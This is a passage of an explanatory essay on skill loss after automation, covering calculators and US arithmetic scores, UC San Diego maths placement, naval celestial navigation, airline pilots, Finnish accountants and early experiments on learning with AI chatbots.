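The best source on unaided arithmetic during these changes is the long-term trend test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests national samples of pupils. The test began in 1973 and had changed little by 1999, but it reported a single average for all of mathematics. Loveless, a researcher at the Brookings Institution and a critic of the teachers' council, therefore picked out the questions that asked only for a calculation and excluded word problems. That left 11 questions for nine-year-olds, 19 for thirteen-year-olds and 12 for seventeen-year-olds. The table shows the average percentage of pupils who answered them correctly without a calculator.

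| Age and skill | Questions | 1982 | 1990 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, addition | 4 | 71.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| 9, subtraction | 3 | 53.4 | 63.4 | 59.7 |
| 9, multiplication | 2 | 37.4 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| 9, division | 2 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 48.3 |
| 13, whole numbers | 9 | 92.7 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| 13, fractions | 4 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.3 |
| 13, percentages | 6 | 39.1 | 38.8 | 46.7 |
| 17, fractions | 3 | 66.9 | 75.8 | 55.5 |
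| 17, percentages | 6 | 56.3 | 66.5 | 70.0 |

Nine-year-olds improved in all four operations in the 1980s, then slipped in all four in the 1990s, though the declines were small enough to be chance. Loveless tested the changes on ten of their questions for statistical significance. Eight had significant gains in the 1980s, and none changed significantly in the 1990s at the usual 5% level. It is safer to say that their arithmetic stopped improving than that it declined.

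Over the whole period, thirteen-year-olds' scores fell about 5 points on fractions and about 3 points on whole numbers, though nearly all of them could still handle whole numbers. Seventeen-year-olds' scores on fractions fell 20 points in the 1990s, which is far too much to be sampling error. But that result comes from only three questions, and the same age group got better at percentages in those years. The cause is more likely something specific to fractions, such as how long schools went on revising them, than a general loss of arithmetic.

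The table leaves out seventeen-year-olds' results on decimals because the published figures are inconsistent. The published 1999 success rate is 46.3% for all pupils, but 81.2% for white pupils, 72.8% for Hispanic pupils and 65.2% for Black pupils. The overall rate cannot plausibly be so far below the rates for the three largest groups. If the group figures are right, skill with decimals rose between 1982 and 1999.

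These changes are small compared with the Dutch fall of about 30 points in written multiplication and division over an equally long period. The American whole-number questions were probably much easier, since about nine in ten thirteen-year-olds got them right. A loss of skill with longer calculations could therefore have gone unnoticed.

Loveless suggested that the reforms of the 1990s contributed to the reversal by bringing in new textbooks, less emphasis on computation and more calculators in classrooms, but accepted that nobody could be certain. The timing fits the results for nine-year-olds. It fits the results for older pupils less well, because thirteen-year-olds were already slipping in the 1980s and both older groups improved at percentages during the reforms.

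The spread of calculators in homes does not explain the pattern. Most American nine-year-olds had access to a calculator by about 1980, and their unaided arithmetic then improved for most of a decade. In the 1990s, schools changed how they taught, including how often they used calculators in lessons, so the direct effect of calculators is again hard to separate from that of the curriculum.

### The same sums with a calculator

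The organisers of the trend test also gave calculators to a randomly chosen group of nine-year-olds for ten of the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four operations, for pupils with and without calculators.

| | 1982 | 1990 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a calculator | 52.1 | 59.1 | 57.2 |
| With a calculator available | 80.8 | 82.9 | 85.3 |
| Difference | 28.7 | 23.8 | 28.1 |

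In 1999 the difference between pupils without a calculator and pupils with one was smallest for addition (78.4% against 87.0%) and largest for multiplication (42.5% against 87.9%). Because pupils were assigned to the groups at random, the calculator must have caused nearly all of the difference. If anything, the figures understate how much using a calculator helps nine-year-olds, since nobody recorded whether the pupils who had one used it.

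Loveless thought the results supported critics' fears that calculators become a crutch. But pupils would score higher with calculators even if calculators had never harmed any of them, because a nine-year-old who has not yet learned to multiply will do better with one. If pupils had grown more dependent on calculators, the gap between scores with and without them should have widened over time. It did widen in the 1990s, but only back to its size in 1982.

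There were few matching questions for thirteen-year-olds, and the calculator made no significant difference on those involving percentages. The difficulty was probably in knowing which calculation to do, as with the English pupils who could not say how many coaches 313 people needed.

Whether pupils could use calculators also affected comparisons between groups. During the 1990s, the gap between white and Black nine-year-olds narrowed in all four operations when calculators were available, but widened in subtraction, multiplication and division when they were not. Black pupils' scores fell significantly on only one of the ten questions, so the widening is uncertain. A ministry that tested only with calculators would have seen the gap narrow and had no way to tell whether the gap in unaided skills was growing.

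The choice also affected national results, according to *Trends in Math Achievement* (Loveless, 2003), presented at a Department of Education mathematics summit. NAEP's second test, called the main test, follows current teaching more closely and allowed fourth-graders a calculator on 35% to 40% of questions. In the 1990s their scores on it rose by 0.29 standard deviations, roughly a year's learning, while nine-year-olds' scores on the trend test rose by 0.03, about a month's. Calculators cannot account for the whole difference, because the main test also contained more geometry, problem solving and data analysis, which schools were now teaching more.

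### The dispute over percentages

The analysis first appeared in *The 2002 Brown Center Report on American Education* (Loveless 2002), which argued that computation skills had stagnated or even declined. Larry Feinberg, spokesman for the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets NAEP's policy, told Mathews (2002) that the analysis was "selective and distorted" because it left out some questions on percentages. He said that with those questions included, arithmetic scores in the 1990s would have held steady for seventeen-year-olds and risen for thirteen-year-olds. Loveless replied that the scores were too low however they were presented.

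The later paper includes percentage questions, and they change the results. If every question counts equally, thirteen-year-olds' average fell by about 2 points in the 1990s without the percentage questions and rose by about 1 point with them. Seventeen-year-olds' average fell by more than 10 points without them and by about 4 with them. The board was therefore right about thirteen-year-olds and partly right about seventeen-year-olds.

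A measure of written calculation can reasonably leave out percentages, since a pupil may fail a percentage question because they don't know what a percentage is. But it would be wrong to describe the result as a measure of arithmetic in general. A single average for "computation" also depends on how many questions of each type the test contains. In the 2003 talk, Loveless called the findings "merely suggestive" because they came from so few questions.

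The Fordham Institute (2002), an education policy organisation, reported that NAEP staff also objected that pupils could not be improving in other branches of mathematics if they could not do basic arithmetic. Loveless replied that pupils could use calculators on the main test. The institute could not decide who was right. The random comparison supports Loveless's reply for nine-year-olds, because it shows how easily a calculator can make up for weak subtraction or multiplication.

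The teachers' council joined in that autumn. Its president, Lott (2002), denied that computation was declining and cited the steady rise in nine- and thirteen-year-olds' trend scores between 1973 and 1996. But those scores cover all of mathematics and could rise while computation stood still. Lott also reported that frequent calculator use went with lower scores in Grade 4 and higher scores in Grades 8 and 12, much as in the 2007 international survey. The higher scores among older pupils may only reflect stronger pupils taking courses that use calculators more. One of the two research reviews Lott relied on came from Texas Instruments, which makes calculators.

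### Thirteen-year-olds since 2012

The latest trend test results, from June 2026, extend the record to more than fifty years. *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026), a release from NCES, the federal statistics agency for education, reports that 70% of thirteen-year-olds reached Level 250 in mathematics, compared with 65% in 1978. Pupils at this level have an initial understanding of the four operations and can solve one-step word problems.

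Thirteen-year-olds' average mathematics scores were among their highest in 2012 and have since fallen 15 points on the test's 500-point scale, according to Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students but warning signs* (2026). Almost 10 of those points were lost after 2020, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9- and 13-Year-Olds* (2026), so about a third of the fall came before the pandemic. Their scores did not change significantly between 2023 and 2025. Nine-year-olds gained 4 points from 2022 to 2025 but remain 4 points below their 2020 average.

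*Reading and Math Scores Rise for Younger Kids, Stall for Teens* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Matthew Soldner, who heads the statistics agency, as saying "This isn't just a pandemic story". Calculators are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, because scores rose for more than three decades after they became cheap. Reading scores also fell, by 7 points, which suggests that some of the problem lies outside mathematics.

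Changes in what pupils study may explain part of the fall in scores. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, 23% of thirteen-year-olds were taking algebra in 2025, down from 34% in 2012. Either schools are putting fewer of them into algebra, which would reduce their practice, or fewer are ready for it. The highest performers still score about the same as their counterparts did in 2012. A cause that affected every pupil equally, such as the mere existence of calculators, would not produce that result, but one that mainly affected pupils with weak foundations could.

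These results do not show how much unaided arithmetic has fallen, because the published averages mix calculation with formulas, facts and applications, and the analysis of separate questions stops in 1999. Repeating that analysis for 2012 and 2025 would show whether thirteen-year-olds have lost skill in calculation in particular or in mathematics generally.

### Remedial mathematics at San Diego

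The American case that has drawn the most attention recently concerns students a few years older. In November 2025, UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) reported that the number of new students with mathematics below high-school level had risen nearly thirtyfold since 2020. They made up about one in eight entrants, and one in twelve entrants were below middle-school level. Their school records were a poor guide to this, as more than a quarter of the students in the lowest course in 2024 had a perfect average in high-school mathematics.

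"Below high-school level" refers to the course a student was placed in, usually based on a test. Until 2023 the university had one remedial course, Math 2, which covered high-school topics. In 2024 it refocused Math 2 on the mathematics of Grades 1 to 8 and added Math 3B for high-school topics. Students in either course count towards the total.

In February 2026 Pamela Burdman of Just Equations, a non-profit concerned with fairness in mathematics education, pointed out that the mathematics department had stopped students from using calculators on the placement test in 2024, which the committee had not mentioned. She argued that this change might explain much of the surge. In *Crisis Construction*, a critique of the campaign that grew out of the report, Bello adds that cut-off scores and course definitions also changed, so the measure did not stay the same.

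If the critics were right about the calculator, the finding would still be worrying. It would mean that hundreds of entrants had been reaching higher courses only because they could use a calculator for arithmetic, and that the ban had exposed an existing weakness.

The UCSD Department of Mathematics responded with yearly figures in *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*. The percentages are shares of all new first-year students.

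| Autumn | Math 2 and Math 3B | All courses below calculus |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 48 (0.8%) | 864 (14.4%) |
| 2020 | 32 (0.5%) | 897 (13.9%) |
| 2021 | 191 (2.5%) | 1,517 (20.2%) |
| 2022 | 390 (6.0%) | 1,852 (28.3%) |
| 2023 | 490 (7.0%) | 1,891 (27.0%) |
| 2024 | 916 (12.5%) | 1,576 (21.5%) |
| 2025 | 921 (11.8%) | 1,283 (16.5%) |

The thirtyfold rise is from 32 students in 2020 to 921. Measured from 2019, the rise is nineteenfold. By 2023, when the department discouraged calculators but had not yet banned them, the number had already reached 490, fifteen times its 2020 level. The ban can therefore account for no more than the later rise to 921.

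Almost all of that increase came in 2024, the year of the ban, the new course and the new cut-off scores. The department attributes it mainly to the cut-offs, which sent many students to Math 3B who would previously have gone straight to the next course, Math 3C. Its main evidence is that the number of students placed below calculus fell by 315 that year, even though the new cut-offs did not affect that boundary. If students had badly needed their calculators, that number should have risen.

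This is good evidence about students near the calculus boundary and weaker evidence about those further below it, who are most likely to struggle with arithmetic. The intake may also have been better prepared in 2024 than in 2023, which would hide some harm from the ban. The department says a calculator would not substantially improve scores because the questions are mostly conceptual, but its reply includes no results for individual questions.

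Failure rates are a better check on whether the ban pushed capable students into courses that were too easy for them, since most such students should have passed comfortably. But 42% of students failed Math 3B in its first term and 51% in its second. The rate fell to 15% in autumn 2025, after the department had adjusted its placement rules and moved more students into Math 2. These results suggest that the new system at first placed students too high.

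On the evidence so far, the calculator rule played a small part at most. The department could measure its effect by applying the 2024 cut-offs to the 2023 test papers. If that put about 900 of the 2023 students in the two lowest courses, the cut-offs alone would explain the jump.

The same table weakens the more alarming readings of the report. The share of entrants in any course below calculus rose from 14.4% in 2019 to a peak of 28.3% in 2022, then fell to 16.5% in 2025. Most of the lasting change is in how far below calculus students start, which depends partly on the department's decisions.

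### What changed in San Diego's intake

The steepest rise came between 2020 and 2022, while placement practice stayed the same. From the 2021 entry, UC San Diego no longer considered SAT scores, and in 2022 it doubled its enrolment from high schools with many disadvantaged pupils, from 894 students to about 1,800. The university found that these schools supplied 159 of the 199 additional Math 2 students that year. The pandemic had also hit such schools hardest.

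Admissions from disadvantaged schools explain only part of the increase. Among entrants from all other schools, the share in the two lowest courses rose from 1.3% in 2021 to 6.9% in 2025, although the 2024 and 2025 cut-offs inflate the later figure. The department surveyed mathematics chairs across the University of California, and those at the other campuses reported that the number of students not ready for precalculus had doubled or tripled in five years. A general decline of that size and a large local effect at San Diego are both plausible.

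The chair of the UCSD Department of Mathematics also listed homework websites such as Chegg and, more recently, AI systems among the national causes. AI chatbots cannot have caused the first surge, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after that year's students had started their courses. They may have affected later entrants, but the placement figures don't show who used them.

The only direct measure of unaided arithmetic was a basic-skills test that the department gave to 138 Math 2 students in autumn 2023. According to a magazine report that Bello quotes, more than 60% could not divide a fraction by two. The students were already in the lowest course and took the test anonymously, with nothing at stake. The result shows that many of them lacked a skill schools teach before high school, but it does not show whether the skill had become rarer, because no earlier group had answered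 the same questions.

In May 2026 science and mathematics professors across the university published an open letter asking it to require the SAT or a similar test again for applicants in their fields. The scores would probably help identify applicants likely to struggle, since school grades are now so uninformative. The scores would be less useful for tracking unaided arithmetic, because every SAT candidate since 2024 has had a calculator for the whole mathematics section. The placement test, which now excludes calculators, could provide a record of unaided arithmetic from 2024 onwards if the department reported scores on a fixed set of questions as well as the courses students entered.

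## Navigators, pilots and accountants after automation

Naval officers, airline pilots and accountants mostly learned their work by hand before a machine took it over. Their cases can therefore be better evidence of atrophy than those of schoolchildren who fail a sum without a calculator, since the children may never have learned how to do it. Employers in all three fields also have a reason to preserve the old skill, because their staff remain responsible when the machine fails.

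In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why manual skill is hard to preserve after automation. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where an experienced operator working by hand can bring the process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments. Once a computer does this, the operator only watches and loses the timing through lack of practice. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they face unusual behaviour with a rusty skill. If the readings then swing about, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last correction was clumsy.

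Monitoring an automated plant doesn't maintain an operator's skills as well as running it by hand. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also forget knowledge of the plant that they don't use, and they acquire it properly only by acting and seeing the results. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, but nobody could expect later ones to have that experience.

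The operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they hardly ever deal with a real fault. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. A simulator can reproduce only the faults someone has foreseen, so operators would also have to learn general strategies for unfamiliar ones.

### Naval officers and the stars

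To find a ship's position from the stars, a navigator measures a star's angle above the horizon with a sextant and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the point on Earth directly beneath the star at that moment. If the star is 50 degrees above the horizon, the ship is 40 degrees of arc from that point, or 2,400 nautical miles at 60 nautical miles per degree. The ship must be somewhere on a circle of that radius. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two places where the circles cross. These are usually so far apart that the navigator knows which one is right.

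A skilled navigator can use the stars to find a ship's position to within about a mile and a half, while the Global Positioning System (GPS) is accurate to within feet. This was a strong reason to drop the older method. Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed the US Navy's training, said that young officers needed the time to learn a complex electronic navigation system, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016).

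Published accounts date the end of celestial navigation in the Navy to 1998, 2000 or 2006, and each date is right for a different part of the service.

| Year | Change in training |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Naval Academy cuts its full course but keeps some lessons |
| 2000 | University officer-training units stop teaching the subject |
| 2006 | The Academy drops it, and the Navy ends training in the fleet |
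| 2011 | The Navy restores training for ships' navigators and their assistants |
| 2015 | The Academy restores three hours of theory |

The 1998 decision followed a curriculum review two years earlier that judged the course outdated. Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* describes how the Academy's head consulted ship commanders, cut the course and added lessons on computer navigation. Ocean Navigator's *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars* explains that midshipmen, the Academy's students, would still learn to use the sextant but would do the calculations with software instead of pencil and paper, contrary to newspaper reports that the sextant was being abandoned. The Academy therefore automated only the arithmetic at first, much as a school might do with long division.

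The remaining teaching of celestial navigation ended within a decade. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's announcement of the subject's return, says it ended in 2000 at the university units and in 2006 at the Academy. Some teaching may have continued after 2006, because an Academy spokeswoman later told Ocean Navigator that officer candidates still got an overview of the theory, though they no longer used a sextant. But the Academy's 2010 curriculum manual did not mention the subject.

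Much of the loss occurred because officers who entered the Navy in those years never learned the skill. Older officers had learned it but rarely practised it. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, a senior navigation instructor at the Academy, spent two weeks studying the stars in 2004 before joining a cruiser, where he never needed a sextant.

The Academy's restored teaching gave the theory only three hours within a broader navigation course, with slides, homework and tests but no sextant, as Ocean Navigator reported. A midshipman who took only these classroom lessons in 2015 would have understood the method but been unable to find a ship's position. Nearly 600 midshipmen also encountered the subject on summer cruises, and the Academy's offshore sailing team used it in a race to Bermuda. Other schools taught more. Students at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian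 ships, spent five hours a week on celestial navigation in class and laboratory, and the Navy's school for surface warfare officers at Newport gave its students 26 hours, including sextant practice.

Most news reports explained the return by fear of attack, since an enemy could jam GPS signals or shoot down the satellites. The Navy's own explanations were less consistent. Its spokeswoman said that fear of cyberattacks played no part in the Academy's decision, while an instructor gave it as one reason for the class (HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*). Arneson thought navigation systems were more likely to be lost to ordinary breakdowns, such as electrical failures, than to cyber threats. White also wanted officers to understand the fundamentals. The Navy clearly wanted a backup, and not only in case of attack.

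The Navy could quickly resume teaching celestial navigation because other people had kept the skill. The Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, partly because its graduates must pass a Coast Guard licence examination that tests it heavily, and one of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy. Enthusiasm alone was less effective at preserving the skill. A retired captain founded a society in the early 1980s to keep it alive, and the society had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002. He told the Associated Press that the old celestial navigators had all died.

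These accounts record hours of teaching, not how accurately officers could fix a position, so they can't show how much skill the Navy lost or recovered. Star sights also would not have prevented every accident that people blame on electronic navigation. In 2013 the minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto a reef near the Philippines. Its digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place, and the crew relied entirely on GPS and failed to heed lighthouses. Even a perfect star sight would only have given the crew the ship's correct position to plot on the same wrong chart.

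After two fatal collisions in 2017, a U.S. Navy review found critical gaps in seamanship and navigation, which led to two new training centres in 2020 (DVIDS's *A new era of maritime excellence*). The surface navigation course at Newport has also grown from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and its students were practising with sextants in May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of War.

The need for a backup has also grown since the Navy gave one up. In October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised ships, ports and yacht crews not to depend entirely on satellites. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reported that interference with the signals affects hundreds of vessels a day, and that investigators and navigation experts linked at least two collisions and groundings to it in 2025. Jammers block the signal, while spoofers feed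 a ship a false position, which is more dangerous because the screen still looks normal. In 1998 such failures were mostly hypothetical. Institutions that drop a skill because the tool replacing it rarely fails are assuming that the tool will stay reliable.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation has better measurements. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their ability to read the instruments and move the controls had declined little. Their memory for procedures, sense of where the aircraft was and ability to recognise faults had deteriorated significantly.

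Airline pilots today rarely go four months without flying, but they hand over most of the work to automation. The autopilot moves the controls, and the flight management computer steers the aircraft through a planned list of waypoints. When pilots fly by hand, the flight director can show them which control movements to make. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested what happens to pilots' skills after years of working like this.

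Researchers recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, and put each in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots flew into Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. The researchers then took away one automated system after another.

Pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. During the arrival, pilots flying by hand went off course on one of 96 assignments. They missed more speed targets by hand than on autopilot, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They struggled more with the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. With the autopilot off, they missed 2 of 32 speed targets in one condition and 12 of 32 in the other. Pilots had the flight director in only one of these conditions, and the paper's text and table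 contradict each other on which condition had more misses.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer. They had to use radio beacons on the ground, which none of them had practised with recently. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so nearly all still knew how to use the equipment. But four did not set the course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum height and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one of the 16 made none of these errors. They mostly went wrong because they did not check the chart, work out where they were or decide what came next, all of which the computer normally does for them.

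The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging behind the true height | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned height |
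| Heading indicator out of line | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. For the first two faults, another instrument in the cockpit gave the correct reading, so failing to check it was a clear lapse. The airspeed fault was harder because no instrument showed the true speed. Even so, only five pilots added thrust at the first stall warning, and half of all the pilots triggered the warning four or more times.

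Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure decline directly. The pilots may never have been much better at diagnosing faults, or diagnosis may be harder than holding a course. Atrophy is the more likely explanation, because their results match those of the 1971 experiment, which tested the same people before and after a gap.

Automation could in principle help pilots keep these mental skills by giving them more time to follow the flight. The researchers therefore asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Casner and colleagues took this to mean that pilots who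 stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show whether wandering thoughts had weakened the pilots' skills over years or merely distracted them on the day.

Flying by hand may also be less secure than these results suggest. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots followed radio beams down to a runway without automated guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, strayed further from the beams than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The two studies are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned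 height, while the larger study scored how closely pilots kept to the path. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still stay within safe limits. Pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

Training rules slow these losses by forcing pilots to practise. According to Casner and colleagues, regulators used the 1971 findings to decide how long a pilot may go without flying. The limit is almost two years for pilots who navigate by looking out of the window and carry no passengers. It is six months for flying by instruments alone, which is more mentally demanding and is a skill that fades faster.

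Limiting how many months pilots can go without flying does little to maintain the skills of those who fly every week with the autopilot on. Many airlines let pilots switch systems off for practice, and 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot. But only two sometimes turned off the flight director as well, and Casner and colleagues doubted that following its cues was enough to maintain instrument-reading skills. Seven pilots had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, yet they handled the three faults no better than the others. The researchers suggested that such training covers only a few familiar failures, the weakness Bainbridge had seen in simulators.

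All 16 pilots had also learned to fly by hand, with considerable practice, before they used much automation. Casner and colleagues cautioned that their findings might not hold if airlines or flight schools cut that early training. If they do cut it, rules on recent practice can maintain only the skills that new pilots have learned. *Flying the Needles* recommends extra manual training for long-haul crews, or letting them alternate between long and short routes.

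### The accountants who lost their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes accountants at a Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees. No regulator checked whether they could still do their work without software. The firm kept other companies' books, including records of fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery. These records are awkward in Finland because company accounts and tax returns treat an asset's loss of value differently. For example, a company might buy a machine for €100,000 and spread the cost over ten years in its accounts, at €10,000 a year, but deduct €25,000 for tax in the first year. Someone has to record the €15,000 difference and keep adjusting it for as long as the company owns the machine.

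In 2008 the firm bought specialised software that did all this. Accountants entered the price of each asset and the method for writing it off, and the software produced a finished tax form and answers to questions the tax office might ask. Seven years later, in 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's computing, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), put the period of use at over a decade, but the later article is probably more reliable because it gives a dated sequence of events.

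Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not add up. Nobody had allocated the differences between the two sets of figures, because the old software had done it automatically and the accountants did not know it needed doing. So they had not included it when they requested features for the new system. The firm had to hire the old software's supplier to trace the errors. When the unit's director asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

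Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained the loss as a feedback loop. A tedious task can become easier in two ways. People can do it attentively until they are good at it, which is slow, or they can hand it to software, which works at once. Handing it over has a side effect that builds on itself:

reliance → complacency → less attention → less skill → a harder task → more reliance

The accountants stopped following what the software was doing and rarely opened its built-in explanations. They also stopped keeping up with tax law, and one recalled often tuning out in training sessions because the software would handle any changes. They no longer checked the software's reports, although they were legally responsible for them. It made hardly any mistakes, so they kept trusting it.

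A second loop involved management. The software saved time and results were good, so managers saw no reason to enforce training. They relied on one accountant to attend outside courses and pass on the lessons. That person left soon after the decision to scrap the software, and the firm lost much of its remaining expertise.

The accountants recovered much of the skill, though with difficulty. They worked backwards from old records to see how the software had reached its figures, studied the regulations and wrote manuals. The firm made outside courses compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. They could still consult the old records, the supplier and the law.

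The feedback loop between complacency and skill loss is plausible but rests on little evidence. The researchers interviewed 16 people, 13 of them at the firm, and only a few had done this work both with and without the software. Nobody tested the accountants' skill, so the findings depend on interviewees' memories. Disuse alone would also have left the accountants unable to do the work in 2015. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure skill several times while the software was in use and see whether complacency came first and the decline then sped up.

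The word "forgotten" also fits only some of the accountants. One of the two interviewed most closely for the 2018 paper had never done the calculations by hand before the software arrived, and so had never learned the skill. Part of the trouble may have been a badly planned change of system, since a written list of everything the old software did would have revealed the missing step.

The firm soon tried to automate the repetitive parts of the work again, but expected its staff to understand the rules. The accountants' manager valued the knowledge they had regained but thought profit margins were too thin to do without automation. A firm that pays its staff to practice skills in ways clients can't see may lose work to competitors that don't.

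### Finding the way without a test

Drivers and walkers who follow satellite navigation have no equivalent of merchant officers' licence examinations, pilots' simulator sessions or the tax office that can catch accountants' mistakes. Schools teach some map reading, but adults don't have to keep it up, and a slow decline in everyday wayfinding could go unmeasured for decades. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention numerous reports that people who depend on satellite guidance tend to get lost without it. These reports are weak evidence of lost skill, because people with a poor sense of direction may rely on guidance most.

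*Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a one-year study by psychologists at the University of Texas at Arlington, funded with $200,000 from the US Department of Defense. The researchers will track what people observe and remember as they move through virtual environments with and without navigation aids. The study had no results when Seck wrote in June 2026. It can show whether an aid makes people less observant while they use it but, like the short calculator trials, it can't show how twenty years of use would affect their ability to find the way without one.

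## Skills after AI assistance: pupils, programmers and doctors

Researchers have tested the effects of AI assistance more directly than those of satellite navigation, by letting people work with an AI system and then giving them similar work without it. People may score low on the second task because their skill has atrophied or because they never acquired it, but they may also still have the skill and try less hard for a while after getting used to help.

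To detect atrophy, researchers would have to test people who can already do a task, let them rely on AI for months or years, and test them again after any dip in effort had passed. Most studies so far last less than two hours.

### Pupils practising with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They divided about fifty classes in Grades 9 to 11 between three conditions. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then pupils practised on set problems and took an exam without books or laptops.

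The three groups of classes differed only in what they could use during the practice period. The first had notes and textbooks. The second also had GPT-4, an AI model made by OpenAI, in an ordinary chat window. The third had a version of GPT-4 whose instructions were to give hints rather than answers, and also included the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table shows average scores, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades.

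| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot and 127% higher with the hints. But pupils who had used the open chatbot then scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had practised without AI, a loss of 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Calculators, by comparison, caused no average loss of unaided arithmetic in the classroom trials.

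The pupils given hints more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than those with a textbook. They still believed they had done better on the exam, and the pupils with the open chatbot did not notice that they had done worse.

When the researchers asked the chatbot the pupils' most common question ("What is the answer?"), it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered practice scores a great deal but had little detectable effect on scores for the corresponding exam questions. Bastani and colleagues therefore concluded that the pupils did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch.

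The exam came minutes after practice and its questions closely matched the practice problems, so the experiment measured a failure to learn from one lesson. Pupils might have caught up before their next school exam, or fallen further behind if they had used the chatbot every day. The experiment also can't show whether the hints version did less harm because it withheld answers or because teachers had given it correct solutions.

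Other experiments have found that AI can improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 participants in which people who got mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. The hints worked at least as well as those written by human tutors. Participants read fixed hints and could not ask the AI to do the problem, so the trial was closer to the Turkish school's hints version than to its open chatbot.

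Undergraduates have also learned more with AI tools not adapted for teaching. In supervised sessions, they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without access to AI. Those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. About 69% of them used the AI, mostly to explain difficult concepts, while only 16% had it draft their answers.

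The difference from the Turkish school may be due to the kind of work. A pupil who copies the answer to a practice problem skips the exercise, but a student who asks what a paragraph means still has to understand the reply. The students may also have been more motivated than the pupils.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This gives no sign that effects grow with time, but university courses can't show the effects of a whole education with AI.

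### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Adults who learned arithmetic long ago are in a different position from pupils still learning it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, such as 5/6 − 1/3 and (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half could use an AI assistant in a sidebar, which already had the correct solution to each problem. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

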